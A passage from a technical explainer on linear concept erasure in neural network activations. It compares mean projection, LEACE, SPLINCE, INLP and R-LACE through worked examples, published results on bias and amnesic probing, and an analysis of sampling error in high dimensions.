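Increasing a from 1 to 3 raises κ and lowers the ratio. The strong concept stretches the cloud along δ, which brings its longest axis closer to δ. Any edit that equalises the means has to close the gap between them, so the variance that mean projection removes unnecessarily becomes a small part of the total. With a weak concept, almost everything mean projection removes is unrelated to the label.

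*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) studies the removal of a document's source or language from text embeddings, where the concept may well be strong. LEACE helped more when the concept lined up with the embeddings' dominant directions. If δ lies exactly along the first principal component, mean projection is the same edit as LEACE, so mean projection may come close to LEACE in the cases where LEACE helps most. Removing principal components without using the labels gave less consistent gains than LEACE and badly hurt results on MTEB, a general benchmark for text embeddings.

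Computing the angle between δ and Σδ tests the eigenvector condition without a matrix inverse, since Σu is the covariance of the activations with their component along u. An angle of zero confirms the condition, but the ratio can be large even when the angle is small. Suppose the component along δ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with a perpendicular coordinate whose variance is 0.0001. Their covariance is only 0.009, so Σδ is within about half a degree of δ, yet R² is 0.81 and the ratio is 5.3. Computing the ratio itself is safer, although it requires an estimate of Σ good enough to invert.

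### Activations with a nonzero mean

So far both edits have left the overall mean in place. Mean projection as usually written, x − (x·u)u, projects through the origin, which shifts the mean unless the data are centred. The proof in *LEACE* separates the cost of moving the mean from everything else. If an edit moves the overall mean by a vector c, its edit size increases by c·c. For mean projection through the origin c is −(u·μ)u, so the edit size becomes

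uᵀΣu + (u·μ)².

For example, raising all four points by 3 gives (1, 5), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). Mean projection still sends every second coordinate to zero, so the edit size rises from 2 to 11, although the concept is no harder to remove. Subtracting ((x − μ)·u)u instead reduces the edit size to 2 again. This correction uses only the overall mean, so there is no good reason to omit it when the edited activations go back into a model.

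A smaller edit than LEACE is possible if someone supplies the true label with each activation. EleutherAI calls this version Oracle LEACE. With labels of 0 and 1, it adds (p − Z)δ to each activation, which moves each class mean to the overall mean and leaves the spread within each class unchanged. Its edit size is p(1 − p)(δ·δ), and no edit that equalises the means can have a smaller one. The other edits add something to this minimum:

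| Edit | Addition to the minimum | Four points | Points raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | None | 1 | 1 |
| LEACE | Within-class variance along δ that the perpendicular part can't predict | 1 | 1 |
| Mean projection, centred | All within-class variance along δ | 2 | 2 |
| Mean projection through the origin | All within-class variance along δ, plus (u·μ)² | 2 | 11 |

LEACE matches the oracle here because its readout gives the label exactly. With real activations the readout makes errors, and LEACE has to move points further than the oracle does. But because the oracle's edit depends on the label, it can add nonlinear information about the concept to the activations. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE and mean projection use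 only the activation, so they can't add information about the label.

### When the smaller edit matters

A smaller edit doesn't always leave more usable information. Applying LEACE to mean-projected activations gives the same result as applying it to the originals, because the two versions differ only along δ, which LEACE deletes. Likewise, applying mean projection after LEACE gives the same result as mean projection alone. You can therefore compute either set of edited activations from the other, up to a known constant, so both contain exactly the same information about the concept and everything else.

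*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a version of this for retrained linear models. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear or logistic regression fitted afterwards makes the same predictions with either, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Estimating Σ therefore doesn't help someone who edits activations and then fits such a classifier.

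With regularisation, the predictions usually differ, because the penalty falls on the large weights needed to use information that an edit has left on a small scale. The choice of edit matters even more when the rest of the model is frozen, since the later layers were fitted to the activations they received during training. Belrose and colleagues found that spectral removal, the orthogonal method, harmed language models' performance more than LEACE did.

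Gaintseva and colleagues provide some evidence from steering, where they compared ordinary reflection across the hyperplane perpendicular to the mean difference with a version that uses the covariance, I − 2δδᵀΣ⁻¹/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Reflection moves every centred activation twice as far as erasure, so the ratio of edit sizes between the two versions is the same as for erasure. On the image generator SDXL, both versions turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Side effects on other prompts were measured with FID, a distance between two sets of images, so a lower value means less change. For prompts about cows, FID was 42.7 with ordinary reflection and 25.2 with the covariance version. The covariance version also changed images of pigs and dogs less, but changed images of legislators slightly more (28.2 against 24.6).

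In Llama-2-7B-chat, the difference between the ordinary and covariance versions depended on the steering strength. The model was steered from toxicity towards helpfulness, and another model scored how well the output preserved four unrelated concepts. The unsteered model scored 8.46, and both versions scored about the same when three times the readout was subtracted. At five times, the ordinary version fell to 3.11 while the covariance version stayed at 8.47. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariance, because the ordinary version also projects through the origin while the covariance version preserves the mean, so some of the damage may have come from moving the mean.

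LEACE is an oblique projection, so unlike an orthogonal projection, it can make a vector longer, by a factor of up to 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and the discriminant direction. In the four-point example, θ is 45 degrees, and LEACE sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Belrose and colleagues found that at certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the output was no longer a number. They therefore blended LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the computed total variance was higher after the edit than before. Any such blend still sends δ to zero, so it preserves linear guardedness.

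In exact arithmetic, this growth should never occur on the data used for fitting, because LEACE reduces the total variance there by exactly the edit size. It must therefore come from activations that the fitted covariance describes poorly, or from numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix. Both causes are most likely when the condition number is large, which is also when LEACE's theoretical benefit is greatest.

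### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE keeps the edit small without knowing what the activations are for. Holstege and colleagues add that information in a method they first called SPLICE and later SPLINCE. Let Y be a label for the task that the model should still perform, and let t = Cov(X, Y). SPLINCE finds the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints:

Pδ = 0 and Pt = t.

The first removes the concept and the second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. For a single concept and a single task, the row-by-row argument still works. The edit again subtracts a multiple of δ, but the readout must now be uncorrelated with Y. The SPLINCE edit is then 1/(1 − r²) times the size of the LEACE edit, where r is the cosine of the angle between δ and t after whitening.

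When r = 0, the two methods coincide. Holstege and colleagues point out that LEACE can change t even if t and δ are at right angles before whitening. The four points show that LEACE can also leave t unchanged when they aren't. If the task is to predict X₁, t = (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees to δ before whitening and 90 degrees after. LEACE leaves t unchanged, but mean projection changes it to (1, 0).

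When r is close to 1, the task and the concept use nearly the same direction, so SPLINCE has to make a very large edit. At r = 0.9, its edit is 5.3 times the size of LEACE's. At r = 1, the constraints contradict each other, so no solution exists. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the task's covariance can distort the activations, and report that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

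They tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, without retraining. The prompts were unfinished sentences about people with various professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, for how strongly people associate it with men, and a factual score, which separates words like "waiter" and "waitress". They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype on whether the model continued with "he" or "she", and keep the influence of the facts. Before the edit, one extra unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. All three methods brought this down to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. Their effects on the factual score were very different:

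| Model | Original | Spectral removal | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Each entry is the factor by which one unit of factual score multiplies the odds of "he". Spectral removal deletes the same direction as LEACE but, like mean projection, ignores the covariance. It lost far more of the factual influence than LEACE did in every model. SPLINCE kept more than LEACE, but in the Llama 2 models it increased the factual influence by more than half, so keeping a covariance fixed at one layer does not keep the model's behaviour fixed.

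SPLINCE also does not keep the task equally predictable. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete δ, so after any of them, the share of the variance in Y that a freshly fitted least-squares predictor explains falls by the same factor of 1 − r². SPLINCE maintains the covariance, but adds enough variance to the activations to cancel the benefit. Its advantage appears when layers are frozen, as above, or regularised. In an experiment on biographies, Holstege and colleagues removed gender and then refitted a regularised classifier to identify professors. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and spectral removal, measured on a test set with no link between gender and profession, grew as they strengthened that link in the training data.

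SPLINCE also can't hide the concept from someone who knows the task label. It keeps a linear task signal by design, so whenever the task and the concept are associated, SPLINCE must leak information about the concept in the way He and colleagues found with chest tubes.

Another approach is to reduce the overlap before erasing. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure overlap by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording what share of another concept's predictability disappears. For least-squares probes and a two-valued concept, this share is r². They then train a transformation of the activations that separates the unwanted concept from the task, and run an existing eraser on the result. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points across their datasets and erasers, with about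 the same leakage. Because the transformation is found by optimisation, the method no longer has a closed form.

### Concepts with many dimensions

For a concept with more than two values, the differences between class means form the columns of a matrix D. If the columns are linearly independent, LEACE becomes I − D(DᵀΣ⁻¹D)⁻¹DᵀΣ⁻¹, and the orthogonal projection is I − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. They agree when Σ maps the span of D onto itself. The individual columns needn't be eigenvectors of Σ, but the deleted components must be uncorrelated with the ones that remain.

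Erasure can remove one more dimension from the activations for each extra dimension of the concept, so erasing N continuous concepts can remove N dimensions. In the experiments of *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), erasing 32 continuous concepts from document embeddings with LEACE removed exactly 32 dimensions, which is usually an acceptable loss for an embedding with hundreds of dimensions.

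When the concept is itself a long vector, erasing it can delete the whole embedding. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, wanted to know what a medical model had learned from raw data beyond the features that experts use. One approach is to erase the experts' features from the raw embedding and look at what is left. In their worked example, the raw embedding holds four independent factors, and the expert embedding holds a copy of each, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Every factor covaries with something in the expert embedding, so linear guardedness requires P to send all four directions to zero. The only such matrix is the zero matrix, so every activation ends up at the same point. LEACE and the orthogonal edit both delete everything here, so knowing Σ doesn't help.

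Tello Ayala and colleagues avoid this by giving up exact erasure. They whiten both embeddings, find the directions in which the two are most strongly correlated, and delete only those with a correlation above a chosen threshold. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors and keeps the others, so a linear predictor can still predict a little about the expert features. Some threshold is hard to avoid with real data, because sampling noise makes correlations that are truly zero appear slightly nonzero. If the concept vector has as many dimensions as the activation, exact erasure will then usually delete everything, even when the two have little in common.

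## Comparing with classifier-based and adversarial removal

Mean projection and LEACE use averages and covariances to calculate which direction to delete. INLP and R-LACE learn the direction by training classifiers, but a direction that predicts a concept well is often a poor one to delete. These methods also take longer and can delete far more than necessary.

### How INLP works

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects out its weight vector w, just as mean projection does with δ. It repeats this on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger class. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the combined edit is a single orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension. With k classes, the classifier has k weight vectors,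 so a round can remove up to k dimensions.

Projecting out w stops that classifier's output from depending on the activation, but other classifiers may still work. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example in which the activation contains two copies of the label, (Z, Z), and the probe uses only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, Z), and a new probe reads the second copy perfectly. The mean difference is (2, 2), so mean projection would remove both copies at once.

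Jiang found the same failure in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the removal lowered one model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth as well as before. A drop in a model's performance is therefore not evidence that the information is gone.

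The result of INLP also depends on the type of classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it on word vectors with support vector machines, whose boundary depends mainly on the points nearest to it, whereas a class mean depends on every point in the class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that projecting out the direction found by a support vector machine rules out a perfect linear classifier but may leave a very accurate one, because the points deep inside each class had little or no influence on the boundary.

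### Reading direction and deleting direction

INLP can go badly wrong, as the four-point example shows. If it uses least-squares regression, its first round deletes the discriminant direction, (−1, 1), with the result shown in the table.

| Point | Z | After mean projection | After one INLP round | After two INLP rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
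| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

After one round, the points lie on a diagonal line with alternating labels, so the best threshold still classifies 75% of them correctly. The second round removes the diagonal, the only remaining direction, so every point lands on the origin. Mean projection keeps X₁ intact and leaves accuracy at 50%.

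INLP might also stop too early here. A regression refitted after the first round explains a fifth of the label's variance, so linear information remains. But its threshold falls in the middle of the line, where it classifies only half the points correctly. An INLP run that stops when the refitted classifier's accuracy reaches chance would therefore stop after the first round and leave the concept readable.

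With least-squares classifiers and unlimited data, INLP succeeds once δ lies in the span of the directions it has removed, because guarding a concept requires equal class means. After k rounds, the removed directions span the same space as Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ᵏδ. If δ lies along a principal axis of the activations, these vectors are all multiples of δ and one round is enough. If δ has components along m principal axes with different variances, INLP needs m rounds. The variances of real activations are rarely exactly equal, so this idealised INLP would usually continue until it had deleted every dimension. In practice, it stops earlier, when the remaining signal is too weak for a new classifier to find.

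Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove a related result about the number of rounds INLP needs. They take a Gaussian signal S, whose sign is the label, and independent noise N, and let the activation be (S + aN, N). INLP removes the label in one round if a = 0 but needs two for any other a, although changing a only changes the coordinates and loses no information. Mean projection deletes the first coordinate and leaves N, whatever the value of a. In trials with a practical optimiser, all 20 runs stopped after one round at a = 0, and all 20 took at least two rounds at each of five other values.

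The number of rounds INLP takes depends on the coordinates and the procedure as well as the concept, so it doesn't measure how many directions the concept occupies, though it is commonly interpreted that way. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, concluded from INLP's many rounds that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word vectors.

Jin and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds does not depend on the coordinates if the covariance defines orthogonality and the classifier's training transforms consistently with the coordinates. With least-squares classifiers, the first round of this version of INLP is exactly LEACE, so one round is enough.

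### How R-LACE works

R-LACE chooses a projection by how badly the best remaining classifier does. Ravfogel and colleagues write this as a *minimax game*, in which one side tries to lower a loss and the other tries to raise it:

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here θ holds the classifier's weights, yₙ is the label of the n-th activation xₙ, and ℓ is the loss. P can be any orthogonal projection that deletes k directions, where the user chooses k.

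For squared loss, the paper's Proposition 3.1 gives an exact solution with a single deleted direction:

v = Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the activations and y is the list of labels. The proof is short. Once v is gone, the projected activations satisfy PXᵀy = 0, so the best weights are zero and the loss is the sum of the squared labels. No projection can force a higher loss, because zero weights are always available to the classifier.

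With centred labels, Xᵀy is the number of examples times the covariance between activation and label, which is a multiple of δ. The squared-loss version of R-LACE is therefore mean projection. Centring the activations instead of the labels has the same effect. If neither is centred and the classes are unequal in size, Xᵀy also contains a multiple of the overall mean, and removing the direction of Xᵀy may leave the class means different.

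Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed form for logistic loss, but the equal-means theorem, published a year later, supplies one. Deleting a single unit direction v changes the mean difference to

Pδ = δ − (v·δ)v,

which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. Mean projection is thus the only rank-one orthogonal projection (one that deletes a single direction) that reduces a logistic regression with a constant term to a constant guess. Since no projection can push the loss above that of the best constant guess, mean projection is also the exact solution of the rank-one game. If R-LACE deletes more directions, their span has to include δ, but the concept puts no constraint on the rest.

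### The Fantope relaxation

Without this shortcut, R-LACE has to search for P numerically. The difficulty is that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set called the *Fantope*, which contains all the averages. If P is to delete k of D dimensions, the Fantope consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. For two dimensions and one deletion, the true projections form a circle and the Fantope is the filled disc. Training then goes as follows:

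1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on the classifier's weights to lower the loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take a gradient step on P to raise the loss.
3. Return P to the Fantope by subtracting the same number from all its eigenvalues and clipping them to between 0 and 1, with the number chosen so that they add up to D − k.
4. After many repetitions, turn P into a true projection by keeping only the D − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

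Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, a kind of game with efficient solvers. That would require the loss to be concave in P, but the score θᵀPx is linear in P, so a convex loss is also convex in P. The four-point example shows the problem. Every matrix strictly inside the disc is invertible, so a classifier with no limit on its weights can undo it and predict Z perfectly, and only a single point on the rim hides Z from the classifier.

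R-LACE's training objective did not converge smoothly in the experiments, so the researchers stopped every 1,000 batches on the word vectors, trained the classifier to convergence against the current P, and kept the projection that gave the highest loss. This check makes R-LACE dependable in practice, but it adds computation to a method whose rank-one answer requires only two averages.

### Word vectors and biographies

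Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP on GloVe word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20 directions. They concluded that a single direction was enough, which revised the earlier claim that dozens to hundreds were needed.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection did equally well on GloVe vectors. With two classes, one projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. With neutral words as a third class, projecting out two mean differences reduced accuracy to 34.18% (chance is 33.3%), while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

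The second test used short biographies from the web, labelled with the person's gender and profession. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by its last-layer vector from the language model BERT, reduced to 300 dimensions. They then erased gender from the vectors and trained new classifiers to predict gender and profession. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on 98,344 test biographies.

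| Method | Directions deleted | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 |
| Guessing the largest class | – | 53.52 | 30.0 |

The first INLP classifier predicted gender almost perfectly, yet removing its direction lowered the accuracy of a new classifier by only a third of a point. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to do what R-LACE did by removing one, and the extra removals lowered profession accuracy by seven points. The loss was much smaller on a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, where removing 100 INLP directions reduced profession accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%.

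Belrose and colleagues repeated the gender test in *LEACE*. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long. They also measured the gap between men and women in the share of people whose profession a classifier got right. Erasing gender reduced the root mean square gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier afterwards raised it to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Gender was still linearly guarded, so linear guarding doesn't ensure equal treatment within each profession.

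Haghighatkhah and colleagues directly targeted this gap by projecting out a separate mean difference for each of the 28 professions. On BERT vectors, this kept profession accuracy slightly higher than 300 rounds of INLP did (75.2% versus 74.7%) but reduced the gap less (52% versus 64%). On simple word-presence vectors, mean projection cut the gap by 99% and INLP by 35%. Neither method was consistently better at making the classifier fair, though mean projection used far fewer directions.

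### INLP's apparent extra benefits

INLP beat mean projection on two tests of word vectors. One was SimLex-999, which compares the similarity of word vectors with human judgements. The correlation was 0.373 for the original vectors, 0.385 after mean projection and 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP. INLP may have done better because it removed subtler traces of gender that distorted the similarities.

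Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already almost unreadable. They therefore replaced the later INLP rounds with projections along random directions, and repeated this 500 times:

| Edit | Mean SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
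| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

Random projections alone produced most of the gain, without any information about gender. The improvement therefore came mainly from reducing the number of dimensions.

The other test was WEAT, which measures whether stereotyped words, such as those for careers, are closer to male or female names, with zero meaning no association. Mean projection left scores of 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110 on three versions of the test, while INLP left 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310. Adding random projections after mean projection gave about the same average as INLP on the first version, a slightly higher one on the second, and a score near zero on the third, where INLP had reversed the bias. Random projections alone made most scores slightly worse, so removing gender first was necessary.

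INLP's extra projections also disturbed the rest of the space. INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words (three per word), while mean projection changed 8.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Unlike R-LACE, which edits only the network's output, the more common adversarial approach changes the network itself. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while training a second classifier, the adversary, to predict gender from the same output vectors. They reversed the adversary's gradient before it reached BERT, so that training pushed BERT towards vectors from which the adversary could not predict gender.

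By the end of training, the adversary predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy, which researchers often take as a sign of success. But new classifiers recovered gender with 99.23% accuracy when the model had been trained against a linear adversary, and 99.57% when the adversary was a small neural network. After ordinary fine-tuning, without an adversary, the accuracy was 96.89%. Like the first round of INLP, adversarial training had stopped one classifier from working without removing the information. R-LACE avoids this by testing each candidate projection against a classifier trained to convergence.

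### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *amnesic probing*, researchers remove a property such as part of speech from a model's activations and measure how much worse the model predicts words. Belrose and colleagues showed that the choice of eraser can change the conclusion. In their part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

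*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE with random controls. The concepts erased were grammatical relations (41 classes), fine parts of speech (45) and coarse parts of speech (12). INLP deleted 779, 765 and 240 directions respectively, some of them overlapping, from vectors with 768 entries. Mean projection and LEACE used one direction per class. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.12 before any edit.

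| Edit | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| As many random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| As many random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than deleting the same number of random directions, so its effect can't show whether BERT uses grammar. With mean projection and LEACE, the random controls reduced performance by less than half a point, and the loss from erasing grammar was clearly larger.

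Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection and LEACE as comparable, and recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. Both methods reduced probe accuracy to similar levels, but BERT's word-prediction accuracy was three to seven points higher after LEACE than after mean projection. One would expect this, since LEACE makes a smaller edit and the later layers are frozen. The results come from single runs, but LEACE preserved more word-prediction accuracy for every property.

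INLP can still support a conclusion if removing random subspaces of the same size does little harm. Jiang used it to delete whole subspaces from two pretrained models, which lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy. With random subspaces deleted instead, they lost under 3%.

*The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), used a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether an answer was correct, and R-LACE reduced the probe to chance. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), a classifier could identify a caption's language with at least 99% accuracy before any edit. LEACE reduced this to chance, but INLP left it at 37–50% after removing 128 dimensions. The practical conclusion here was still the same, because both methods had little effect on how well the models matched images to captions. LEACE changed matching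 by at most 1.5 points, and INLP changed the average for any group of languages by at most 2.2 points.

The benchmark by Pont and Garth is less favourable to the one-step methods. They removed an unwanted concept from four datasets, then measured task accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. They compared only edits with linear leakage below 10%, on a scale where zero is chance. On the biographies, INLP, LEACE and R-LACE were nearly tied at 59.47%, 59.47% and 59.53%. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, INLP scored 27.88%, LEACE 13.71% and R-LACE 14.55%. INLP was also slightly ahead on the other two datasets.

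Part of INLP's lead may come from the leakage limit. Its Waterbirds result had 6.88% leakage, so INLP had not removed the concept completely, and what remained may have helped with the task. Pont and Garth did not test mean projection, but it would probably have scored close to LEACE, since both delete the same direction.

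## Estimating the direction from real examples

The guarantees so far use the true class means. In practice, we estimate those means from a sample, and the edit makes the class means of that sample equal. The class means of new activations still differ slightly in every entry, and over thousands of entries these differences can add up to a gap that a linear probe can use.

### The angle between the true and the estimated direction

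Suppose the activation has d independent entries, each with variance 1 within a class, and the true mean difference δ has length 10. With m examples per class, our estimate is δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. Each entry of a class mean has variance 1/m, so each entry of ξ has variance 2/m. With 500 examples per class, this is only 0.004, but over 4,096 entries it adds up to a squared length of about 16.4, so ξ is about 4 units long.

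A random error in so many dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to δ. The vectors δ and ξ are then the short sides of a right-angled triangle with δ̂ as its long side, and the angle θ between δ and δ̂ satisfies

sin²θ = |ξ|² / (|δ|² + |ξ|²) = 16.4 / 116.4 = 0.141.

This makes θ about 22 degrees. Projecting out δ̂ leaves the part of δ perpendicular to it, which has length 10 × sin θ = 3.75. The variance in the remaining directions is still 1, so the class means are 3.75 standard deviations apart. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means classifies an example correctly with probability Φ(3.75/2), about 97%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

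| Dimensions | Squared length of ξ | Angle θ | Remaining gap | Best linear probe | Probe from 500 new examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16.4 | 22° | 3.75 | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.6° | 0.63 | 62% | 59% |

The last column is for a probe whose weights are the mean difference of the new examples. This mean difference has its own sampling error, so the probe does worse than one that uses the exact remaining gap.

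A stronger concept doesn't reduce this leak. As δ gets longer, the remaining gap approaches the length of ξ, about 4.05, and the best probe's accuracy approaches 98%. The edit hardly erases a weak concept. If the true gap is 1, the edit lowers the best linear probe's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.6%. More data does reduce the leak. Holding the best probe to 55% accuracy on a strong concept takes about 130,000 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, and about 3,100 in 100 dimensions.

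For classes of unequal size, He and colleagues give the squared remaining gap as roughly (d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)), where n is the total number of examples and p is the share with the concept. If the concept is rare, the number of examples that have it matters most. In their experiment on faces, they fitted each eraser on roughly 93,000 photographs with 768-dimensional activations. For that setup, the formula predicts that the best linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.55 for an attribute that half the faces have, and 0.62 for one that 5% have. Sampling error can therefore explain the averages of 0.538 to 0.554 that linear probes reached on new faces.

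### How many dimensions count

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The usual measure of this is the *participation ratio*,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spectrum. It equals d for a perfectly round cloud and 1 for a cloud along a single line.

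Measured effective dimensions are low. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which have 8,192 entries. It reports an effective dimension of fewer than 100 in one place and less than 200 in another, and cites earlier work that found tens to hundreds. Effective dimension also depends on the layer. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which covers seven models, measures of how concentrated the spectrum is followed a U-shape from the first layer to the last.

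A small sample makes the effective dimension look lower than it is. *Intention Collapse* (2026) notes that a covariance matrix from N examples has rank at most N − 1, which caps any estimate based on its eigenvalues. The participation ratio can be too low even when it is well below this cap. For example, 4,096 equally active dimensions measured with 1,000 examples would give a ratio of about 800. This bias can't explain a value below 200 in data with about 1,200 statements for most types of truth.

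A participation ratio (PR) of 100 lowers accuracy from 97% to 62% only for some probes. After the edit, the remaining gap between the class means is nearly all sampling error, with variance 2λᵢ/m along principal axis i. A probe that uses this gap as its weights separates the classes by about √(2PR/m) standard deviations. With PR = 100 and m = 500, this is 0.63, which gives 62% accuracy. But the best linear probe divides each weight by λᵢ and separates the classes by √(2d/m) standard deviations, where d is the number of directions with any variance. If all 4,096 directions vary even a little, this probe still reaches about 97%.

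So the 62% holds against everyone only if the other 3,996 directions have no variance. Otherwise, it holds only against people who can't estimate the small eigenvalues well enough to use them. Estimating them takes a lot of data, which is also a problem for erasers that use the covariance.

### When a noisy covariance is worse than none

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares two ways of classifying normally distributed data. Fisher's rule uses the weights Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, where Σ̂ is the estimated within-class covariance and δ̂ is the estimated difference between the class means. The *independence rule*, also called naive Bayes, keeps the variance of each coordinate but sets every correlation to zero. Bickel and Levina proved that as the ratio of dimensions to training examples grows without limit, the worst-case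 error of Fisher's rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The independence rule still has a useful bound on its worst-case error as long as the correlation matrix is well conditioned.

Inverting the estimated covariance matrix amplifies sampling error. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 900 directions, and we estimate the covariance from 1,000 examples. The estimated eigenvalues then range from about 0.003 to 3.8. The inverse multiplies components along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues by nearly 400, although those eigenvalues are small only by chance.

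*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives formulas for the resulting accuracy. For a true gap of 2 in this example, the best possible rule is right 84% of the time, the mean difference 77%, and Fisher's rule 59%. If half the directions instead have variance 0.1 and the other half 1.9, with the gap spread evenly over all of them and 1,800 examples, Fisher's rule rises to 94% while the mean difference stays at 77%. Ignoring the covariance is a good idea when data are scarce or the variance is nearly the same in every direction, and a poor one otherwise.

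Bickel and Levina derive their bound for the independence rule from Kantorovich's inequality, which also limits how much larger mean projection's edit can be than LEACE's. If the best possible error is 5%, the independence rule's error is at most about 6% when the condition number of the correlation matrix is 2, 17% when it is 10, and 28% when it is 30. When every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, the condition number grows with the dimension and the worst-case error is again 50%. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) adds that naive Bayes matches Fisher's rule only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the covariance, which is also the condition for mean projection to equal LEACE.

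The theorem also assumes that the class means are well estimated. Bickel and Levina shrink the estimated means and require the true means to be small in all but the early coordinates. Otherwise, errors in the means accumulate too, and according to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), the independence rule can then do no better than random guessing unless the signal is very strong. The 22-degree error above is an example of this accumulation, and leaving out the covariance does not reduce it.

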